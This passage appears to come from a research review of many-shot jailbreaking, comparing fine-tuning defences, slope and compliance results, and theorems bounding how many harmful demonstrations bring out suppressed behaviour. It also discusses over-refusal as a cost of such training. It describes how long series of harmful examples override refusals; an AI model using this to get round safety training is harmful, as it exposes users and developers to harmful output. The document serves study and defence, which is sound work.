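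This slope is for harmless demonstrations, however. Dai and Patel don't give a coefficient for harmful demonstrations at each stage, so it isn't clear whether DPO also weakened the effect of harmful ones. The DPO stage used different data from the SFT stage, so the data may have mattered more than the method. Dai and Patel also leave open whether DPO separated refusal from general cooperativeness inside the network or only in its behaviour.

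### A curve that went almost flat

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on much longer series of examples than Anthropic had used. Their training prompts contained 8 to 49 answers to harmful questions, or 8 to 65 insulting answers to harmless ones. Each prompt ended with a reply that refused a harmful question or politely answered a harmless one. In the main experiment, they computed the loss on these prompts only on the final reply. The training set also included ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, to preserve the model's other abilities.

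The model was tested on new examples from the two collections used in training (Harmful1 and Insults) and from two other collections of harmful requests (Harmful2 and Harmful3). In the table below, a negative slope means demonstrations made the undesired answer more likely, and a positive slope means they made it less likely. The "stripped" figures come from tests of the defence that removes the standard markers of who is speaking.

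| Test set | Slope before training, stripped | Slope after training, stripped | Slope after training, standard markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | +0.001 |

(The margins of error are 0.001 or 0.002. With standard markers, the slopes before training were steeper than the stripped ones on the three harmful sets and the same on Insults.)

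Training removed the downward slope on three of the four sets. On Harmful1 it only reduced the slope, which is surprising because the training data included examples from that collection. The intercepts hardly moved. In the stripped condition they rose by 0.05 on Harmful1 and 0.03 on Harmful2, and changed by 0.01 or less on the other two. This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's result.

The model's own answers also improved. Two language models judged its replies after 48 demonstrations (28 on Harmful3), with the standard markers in place.

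| Test set | Judged appropriate before training | Judged appropriate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 55% | 98% |
| Harmful2 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful3 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | 4% | 99% |

(These are averages of the two judges' figures.)

Meta had reportedly already given Llama 3.1 some SFT against many-shot jailbreaking. The additional training still made a large difference, so the details of such training seem to matter a lot.

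#### The projected failure

Because the slope on Harmful1 was still negative, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many demonstrations it would take for the trained model to begin to fail. In their data, harmful answers seemed to start appearing when the average NLL per token fell to about 1.0. The trained model's curve would reach that level at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens.

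This estimate is very rough because, on a curve this shallow, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the result. The logarithm of an NLL of 1.0 is 0. With the markers stripped, the model before training had already reached −0.06 on Harmful1, and the judges still rated 99% of its answers appropriate. If failures began only at −0.06, the trained model's curve would not reach that value until about 14,000 demonstrations.

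The estimate also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the lengths used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curves could turn downwards in longer prompts. They think this is unlikely because Anthropic saw no change of slope over hundreds of demonstrations, but Anthropic's long curves came from models without this training. Ackerman and Panickssery treated 8,192 tokens as Llama's limit, but Llama 3.1 accepts 128,000, so longer prompts could test the prediction on the same model.

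#### What a positive slope could mean

On Harmful2, the trained model became less likely to give a harmful answer as the number of harmful demonstrations grew. A fixed gate would produce a flat curve. Bayes' rule may explain the decline. Every series of bad answers in the training data ended with a proper reply, so a learner that had seen many such documents would treat a run of harmful answers as evidence that a refusal comes next.

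On this view, training changed what the demonstrations are evidence for, and the refusal is still a prediction from the context. Whether the curve stays flat would then depend on how closely new prompts resemble the ones used in training. The protection extended to two sets of harmful requests not used in training, but all the tests used the same basic pattern of a long series of demonstrations followed by one request.

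### What the training cost

Anthropic expected a trade-off because training a model to ignore harmful demonstrations might make it worse at learning from examples in general, if the same circuits handle both. Ackerman and Panickssery ran into this problem when they tried activation steering, using directions meant to help the model distinguish its own words from a user's. The steering either had too little effect or disrupted normal learning from the prompt as well.

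Fine-tuning mostly avoided the problem. Ackerman and Panickssery checked for three kinds of damage:

- **Refusing too much.** They used 200 requests that a model ought to refuse and 200 harmless ones that sound dangerous, all from a test set called OR-Bench. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than before, and at least as many of the harmful ones.
- **Learning from examples.** In the parity task, each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of 16 labels, "evens" or "odds". The model had no instructions and had to work out the rule from up to 64 examples. It did as well as before training.
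- **Conversation.** Its score did not drop on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns.

The parity result is encouraging but narrow. The training data included number-sequence puzzles to preserve this ability, and ones and zeros have little in common with most things people teach a model by example. A more informative test would check whether the trained model still picks up a persona or flipped labels as quickly as before. If it did, training would have made refusals resist in-context evidence while leaving other defaults open to it, as a developer would want.

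The clearest drawback was in long ordinary conversations, where language-model judges comparing pairs of answers preferred the original model's. In the published examples, the original model's answers were often more detailed, with bulleted lists where the trained model wrote a short paragraph. When the judges rated each answer separately, the difference was not statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a large drop. On conversations from a public chat site, one judge rated 78% of the original model's answers appropriate and 69% of the trained model's, and the margin of error allowed for a drop of up to 21 percentage points. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

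### Why the results disagree

The experiments differed in several ways at once. The table compares Anthropic's SFT run with the fine-tuning of Llama.

| | Anthropic | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | From the Claude family | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Demonstrations in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Demonstrations in tests | 1 to 30 | 0 to 48 |
| Amount of training | Up to about 1.07 billion tokens | About 4,000 examples, at most 33 million tokens |
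| Text that training made more likely | The final answer, and possibly more | The final reply to each series |
| NLL | Whole answer | Average per token |
| Effect on the intercept | Rose | Little change |
| Effect on the slope | Little change | Much flatter |

The amount of training can't explain the disagreement, since Anthropic used over 30 times as many tokens and had less effect on the slope.

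#### The length of the series

The Llama tests stayed almost entirely within the lengths used in training, while Anthropic tested series up to three times as long as any its model had trained on. Training might flatten the curve only over the lengths it covers. But on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of Anthropic's test range was also within the trained lengths. If the curve were flat there and steep beyond them, the fitted exponent should have fallen noticeably.

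A more likely explanation is that a model makes few mistakes after a short series of demonstrations, so training on short series has little to correct. Five demonstrations did not visibly affect Claude 2.0. If the model in Anthropic's SFT run was similar, it would already have refused after most of the series it trained on, and would have learned little about resisting longer ones. Before its extra training, Llama gave inappropriate answers to 45% of the Harmful1 questions after 48 demonstrations, and insulted the user 96% of the time. Training on series of that length therefore gave it many mistakes to correct.

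#### The text that training made more likely

If Anthropic's training also made the harmful demonstrations in the prompt more likely, it could have taught the model both to continue a harmful pattern and to stop at the end. Anthropic's description of its training data doesn't make clear whether this happened.

Another experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery makes this explanation less convincing. They also trained a version of Llama to predict some of the bad answers within the series, which flattened the slopes very effectively. They decided not to use the method because the model might learn the harmful behaviour. The slopes might also have flattened because the model had become familiar with such answers, as in Anthropic's curve for harmless answers. A model that has already learned to write such answers has less to gain from seeing them in the prompt.

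#### The measure

For answers of equal length, averaging the NLL per token doesn't by itself change the slope. But most of a long answer's NLL reflects its style, which can hide training's effect on the refusal.

Suppose the opening words of a harmful answer contribute 10 to the NLL with one demonstration and 2 with 64, while the rest contributes 450 and then 390. The total falls from 460 to 392, an exponent of 0.038. Now suppose training fixes the opening's contribution at 20, however many demonstrations there are. The total falls from 470 to 410, an exponent of 0.033. The plot would show a higher curve with nearly the same slope, even though demonstrations no longer had any effect on the refusal.

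Anthropic's result could therefore hide a real change in how its models refuse. Anthropic reported the effects of training as NLL, without judged compliance rates that might have revealed it. The demonstrations in the Llama experiment were also shorter, averaging at most about 170 tokens, compared with roughly 350 in Anthropic's longest prompts, so the opening words probably carried more weight.

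Style can't explain the flat slopes in Llama, though. If the model were still learning the style of the harmful answers, their NLL would have kept falling. The model seems to have stopped imitating them almost entirely, at least on three of the test sets.

#### The model

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper curves, so a large model's curve may be harder to flatten than that of a model with 8 billion parameters. The two studies also disagree about the effect of altering the markers of who is speaking, which involves no training. Anthropic found that this changed the intercept but not the slope, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that it changed the slope on all three sets of harmful requests. Some of the disagreement about training may therefore come from differences between the models or the measurements.

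### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody seems to have repeated either training experiment on a 2026 model. Chen and colleagues compared their method with MTSA and MUSE, two defences that fine-tune a model on safety data. But they measured how often attacks succeeded, which doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the intercept or the slope. GPT-OSS-20B's flat compliance curve would fit successful training of this kind, but there is no version from before its safety training to compare it with.

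A researcher could resolve much of the disagreement by training four copies of one open model. Two would train on series of 1 to 10 demonstrations and two on series of 8 to 65, with the same total amount of text. Within each pair, one copy would learn only from the final reply and the other from the entire prompt. The researcher would then measure the probability of the opening words, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the whole answer and the judged compliance rate for each copy.

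If only the copies trained on long series had flat curves, the length of the series would explain most of the disagreement. If compliance stayed flat in every copy while the NLL of the whole answer kept falling, the choice of measure would be the more likely cause. If all four copies had flat curves on every measure, the cause would probably be a difference between Claude and Llama or the rest of the training data.

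The tests should continue to about 1,000 demonstrations, which would fit into Llama 3.1's maximum prompt if each were as long as those Ackerman and Panickssery used. If the curve stayed flat up to 65 demonstrations and then began to fall, that would show that the model had learned to resist only series of familiar length. Testing the same copies on personas and flipped labels would show whether they had learned to resist harmful demonstrations in particular or had become worse at learning from any demonstrations that contradict a default.

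## Can any disposition be trained to hold at every context length?

Two theorems from 2023 suggest that no disposition can be trained to hold at every context length. Under their assumptions, a behaviour that training has made rare will return after a long enough prompt, and the prompt needn't be very long. But a trained model might not satisfy all of those assumptions, and experiments with labels, facts and personas show that training can greatly change how much weight a model gives its context.

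### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text and a well-behaved one:

P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a whole text, P₋ is the text's probability under the ill-behaved part, and P₊ is its probability under the well-behaved part. The weight w is the share of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything, and safety training makes it small. (Wolf and colleagues write it as α, the letter that the power law uses for its exponent.)

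The theorem requires the ill-behaved part to stay ill-behaved after any prompt. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the ill-behaved part's expected score must never rise above some negative number g. The theorem also requires the two parts to remain distinguishable. In text from the ill-behaved part, each new sentence's log likelihood must be on average more than β higher under that part than under the well-behaved one, however long the text already is.

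Then for any small number ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below g + ε. The model now behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. The length of this prompt in sentences is

(1/β) × [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

The logarithm of w appears because, by Bayes' rule, each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved part by about e^β, so the number of sentences needed to overcome low starting odds grows only in proportion to ln(1/w). For Llama models and traits such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/w) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. Raising ln(1/w) from 18 to 30 makes the ill-behaved part about 160,000 times rarer, but with β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the required prompt grows only from five sentences to seven.

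Other safeguards also increase the required prompt length by only a finite amount. A standing instruction to behave well increases it roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length. Generating n answers and keeping the best one adds ln(n)/β sentences, which is 1.4 sentences for 1,000 answers if β is 5.

These estimates are rough, because nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved part. They estimated that about three sentences of disagreeable text would make the original chat model disagreeable, which was close to what they observed. Disagreeableness is a mild persona, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals.

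They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for its base model. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it out.

### A matching bound on demonstrations

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, use the same kind of mixture but count demonstrations instead of sentences. They prove that the model's expected harmfulness comes within ε of the harmful part's after k harmful demonstrations, where

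k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε)]

Δ is the minimum evidence in one demonstration, meaning that each demonstrated answer must be more than e^Δ times as likely under the harmful part as under the safe part. If Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a harmful part with a weight of one in a million takes 17 demonstrations to bring out, and one in a billion takes 24. If Δ is only 0.2, the one-in-a-million case takes 85, which is within the range where Claude 2.0 stopped refusing deception requests.

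For demonstrations of refusal, the bound has 1 − w in place of w. Since w is close to zero in a safety-trained model, the term containing 1 − w is nearly zero, and three refusals would be enough with Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. This applies only to prompts without harmful demonstrations.

### What a real model may break

The condition that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved is much stronger than it looks. Wolf and colleagues describe their result as applying to any behaviour that a model has some finite probability of showing, which would cover nearly everything. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) make the related point that many common post-training methods only shift probability between outputs, so whatever was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

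But w is not the probability of a single bad answer. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, regardless of what comes before them. Every harmful answer is possible, yet the probability of ten in a row is 10^(−20), and of a hundred in a row 10^(−200). A part that always complied would contribute at least w to the probability of a compliant series of any length. No w above zero is consistent with this model, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. (With a finite context, w can be above zero, but it is then so small that the required prompt is longer than the context.)

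The assumption therefore contains much of the conclusion. If a part that always complies has any fixed weight, the model must assign a higher and higher probability to another harmful answer as a series of them grows. Whether a real model has such a part is an empirical question. In its refusals, Claude 2.0 behaved as if it had one, while GPT-OSS-20B showed no sign of one with up to 128 demonstrations.

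Training can also target this assumption directly. For instance, after Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, the best explanation for a series of harmful answers may be a source that refuses the next request.

Real models also violate the condition that every demonstration carries at least a fixed amount of evidence, since later demonstrations usually add less than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix. If the evidence in the nth sentence falls as β/n^η, with η below 1, the total still grows without limit, so the ill-behaved part eventually dominates. The belief model has the same form.

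Wei and colleagues also assume that each part answers a request in the same way whatever came before it, and that the requests are equally likely under both parts. If both assumptions hold, the order of the demonstrations can't matter, but Dai and Patel found that order alone changed Gemma's compliance by 35 percentage points. A series of dangerous questions may also itself be evidence, if it makes the conversation look like an attack.

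### Conditions for holding at any length

We can infer from the formulas that a disposition could hold at every context length under any of four conditions, and that a fifth condition protects only a particular model. Nobody has shown that a real model meets any of the first four at unlimited length.

| Condition | In the formulas | Override curve |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour has no weight | w = 0 | Flat at zero |
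| Demonstrations carry no evidence | Δ = 0, or γ = 0 in the belief model | Flat at its starting level |
| Evidence shrinks quickly | α above 1 | Rises, then levels off |
| The floor is high | Large K | NLL levels off at K |
| The context ends first | Crossover point beyond the maximum prompt length | Still rising when the prompt is full |

Wei and colleagues consider a weight of exactly zero unrealistic, because language is complex and training text contains toxic material. They are surely right about single answers, but the weight of a part that complies indefinitely could still be zero, as in the model that complies 1% of the time at every context length.

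Demonstrations carry no evidence about whether the assistant would comply with the next request if the model assigns them the same probability either way. For example, the model might treat them as text that a user pasted in, which reveals nothing about the assistant's own habits. For refusals to hold, the demonstrations only need to be uninformative about the decision to refuse, so they could still teach the model a format or a writing style.

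In the belief model, each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before: the nth adds A × n^(−α) to the log odds of the demonstrated behaviour. If α is above 1, the total has a finite limit, which is 2.61 × A when α = 1.5. With that α and A = 2, the probability of the behaviour levels off at about 31% if the log odds start at −6, and at 0.8% if they start at −10. Ordinary safety training that only lowers the starting point therefore gives permanent protection when α is above 1, but only delays the behaviour when α is 1 or less.

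If α is exactly 1, the sum grows without limit but extremely slowly. With A = 2, it takes 83 demonstrations to overcome log odds of −10, about 12,000 to overcome −20, and about 270 million to overcome −40. A developer might not care about the difference between growth this slow and a true limit.

A high floor of K = 7 keeps the geometric mean of an answer's probability below 0.1%, which would be a substantial barrier for one-word answers but not for long ones.

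A prompt of a million tokens holds about 2,900 demonstrations of 350 tokens each. In the belief model with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a refusal would still be more likely than compliance at the end of such a prompt only if the log odds of complying started below about −53. With γ = 0.1, they would only have to start below −5.3, a probability of about 0.5%. Reducing the weight of each demonstration can therefore do far more to preserve refusals than making compliance rarer at the start. But with a prompt of ten million tokens, the log odds would have to start below about −17, even with γ = 0.1.

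### Training changes how much context counts

Ackerman and Panickssery's flatter slopes suggest that training can change how much demonstrations affect refusals. Experiments outside safety suggest that the effect of demonstrations is trainable there too, and the clearest of these experiments are about the meanings of labels.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* found that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, made Google's PaLM models better at learning from examples but also more reliant on the ordinary meanings of words. When the examples in a prompt had flipped labels, the instruction-tuned models, called Flan-PaLM, were less likely to follow them than the original PaLM models were. With nonsense labels, which a model can learn only from the examples, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 percentage points higher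 than the PaLM model of the same size.

A team with many of the same members then reversed the effect in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on examples from 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar", so the model could work out each task only from the examples. None of the training data had flipped labels.

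They tested the models with four examples per label on tasks with two flipped labels, and scored the answers against those labels.

| Model | Gain with flipped labels | Change with ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | +26.5 | −6.3 or −7.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | +33.7 | +1.2 or +0.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | +34.0 | +2.2 or +1.4 |

(The figures are percentage points. In the last column, the first figure is for prompts with task instructions and the second for prompts without them.)

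After symbol tuning, the models mostly stopped following the default, but their average accuracy on the flipped labels was still not significantly better than guessing. On some datasets, though, they clearly followed the flipped rule. Most of the training's effect on ordinary and arbitrary labels came within 1,000 to 2,000 steps, compared with at least 21,000 steps for the original instruction tuning. A fairly small amount of training can therefore change how a model weighs a default against examples, even when the training never includes a conflict between the two.

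Later work on facts suggests that instruction tuning gives models only narrow protection against false claims in context. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of base and tuned models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, on false claims about well-known facts. When the claim was a single sentence, the base models followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22% to 37%. When a coherent passage supported the same claim, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time, almost as often as the base models.

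Pandere and colleagues also compared the attention heads that determine whether a model follows its context or its memory before and after tuning. Mostly the same heads mattered, but their influence had changed. For facts, training seems to have adjusted an existing competition between context and memory rather than built a new barrier. Under the default hypotheses, training does the same for refusals.

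Other comparisons show similar limits. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), instruction tuning reduced the accuracy lost to added context by 40% to 70% but never eliminated the loss. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that contradictory context generally swayed base models at least as easily as tuned ones. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed with the belief in the prompt 18.1% more often than the base version.

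Training against personas has worked more completely. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied prompts containing up to 32 biographical facts that together lead a model to take on a historical or fictional identity. They trained Gemma-3-27B to answer as it would have without the facts, using 200 prompts about one person, Hitler, and 200 ordinary examples. After training, the model adopted none of the 44 identities tested, at any number of facts tested, although the training had covered only one of them.

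A flat curve up to 32 facts doesn't show what would happen with 3,000. The 44 identities also included harmless cultural figures, so the model may have become less likely to play roles that users want. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes models less sensitive to persona prompts but worse at role-play.

Training can also make a chosen persona more durable. In *Open Character Training* (2025), when a user told models to drop their character, models fine-tuned to have one kept it more reliably than models given one in a system prompt. This shows resistance to an instruction, but not to accumulating examples.

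### Ignoring only the harmful examples

A model that ignored all demonstrations would keep every disposition at any context length, but it would lose in-context learning. Developers need a model that disregards demonstrations of harmful answers and still learns from useful ones. Researchers have given this selectivity problem a good deal of attention in 2026, mostly for facts and opinions.

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) tests models with a user who disagrees and a prompt that states how reliable the user is. The model should change its answer for a reliable source but not for a merely insistent one. Fine-tuning only on resistance to pressure taught the model to resist even pressure phrased in new ways, but its rate of updating on real evidence fell to 0.01. Training on both kinds of case preserved both abilities.

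*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) describes the same trade-off. Models trained only to resist persuasion accepted misinformation 45.69 percentage points less often than before, while balanced training reduced acceptance by 38.13 points. But when a user asked whether they were sure, the models trained only to resist were right just 43.87% of the time, partly because some had learned not to answer. Models with balanced training were consistently the most accurate after that question.

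Demonstrations make the problem harder because a consistent series of examples is normally a good reason to follow a rule. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested six leading models on 3,500 items with demonstrations of a false scientific rule and cues that the rule was, for instance, someone's personal theory. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer rather than the one the rule implied 55% of the time, and the other five models did so between 14% and 45% of the time.

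Larger models were no safer. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 base model tested, the score on ordinary in-context learning rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, while the share of true answers fell slightly, from 27.58% to 24.12%. Symbol tuning and a related method, MetaICL, made models even more likely to follow false rules and lowered accuracy on the true answers by up to 14.95 percentage points.

Li and colleagues propose training on pairs of prompts that ask the same question. The demonstrated rule applies to the question in one prompt but not in the other. The model learns only from the final answer, without a label showing whether the rule applies. Across four models, this raised accuracy on the true answers by 9.20 percentage points and the score on ordinary in-context learning by 5.84. Because both prompts in a pair have the same correct answer, a model could have learned to ignore the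 demonstrations, but the higher in-context learning score suggests that it didn't.

The true answer may not always be the right one in this test. Someone who works through ten examples of an invented theory may well want the theory's answer to the eleventh. Flipped labels raise the same problem, because the examples alone don't show whether the user made a mistake or changed the rules on purpose.

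Refusals may be an easier case, because the final request often provides the missing information. If a request is dangerous enough, no examples should change the answer, so the model can ignore them for that request and still learn from them on everything else. Borderline requests are harder. A conversation full of routine questions from a hospital pharmacist is a legitimate reason to answer a question about lethal doses, and a model trained to disregard such context would refuse people it should help.

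Even selective training may protect only against prompts that resemble the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training Claude on cases like those in a misconduct test improved its behaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Training it on a much smaller set of conversations about users' ethical dilemmas improved both. For many-shot jailbreaking, this suggests testing a trained model on series that differ from the training data in topic and format as well as length.
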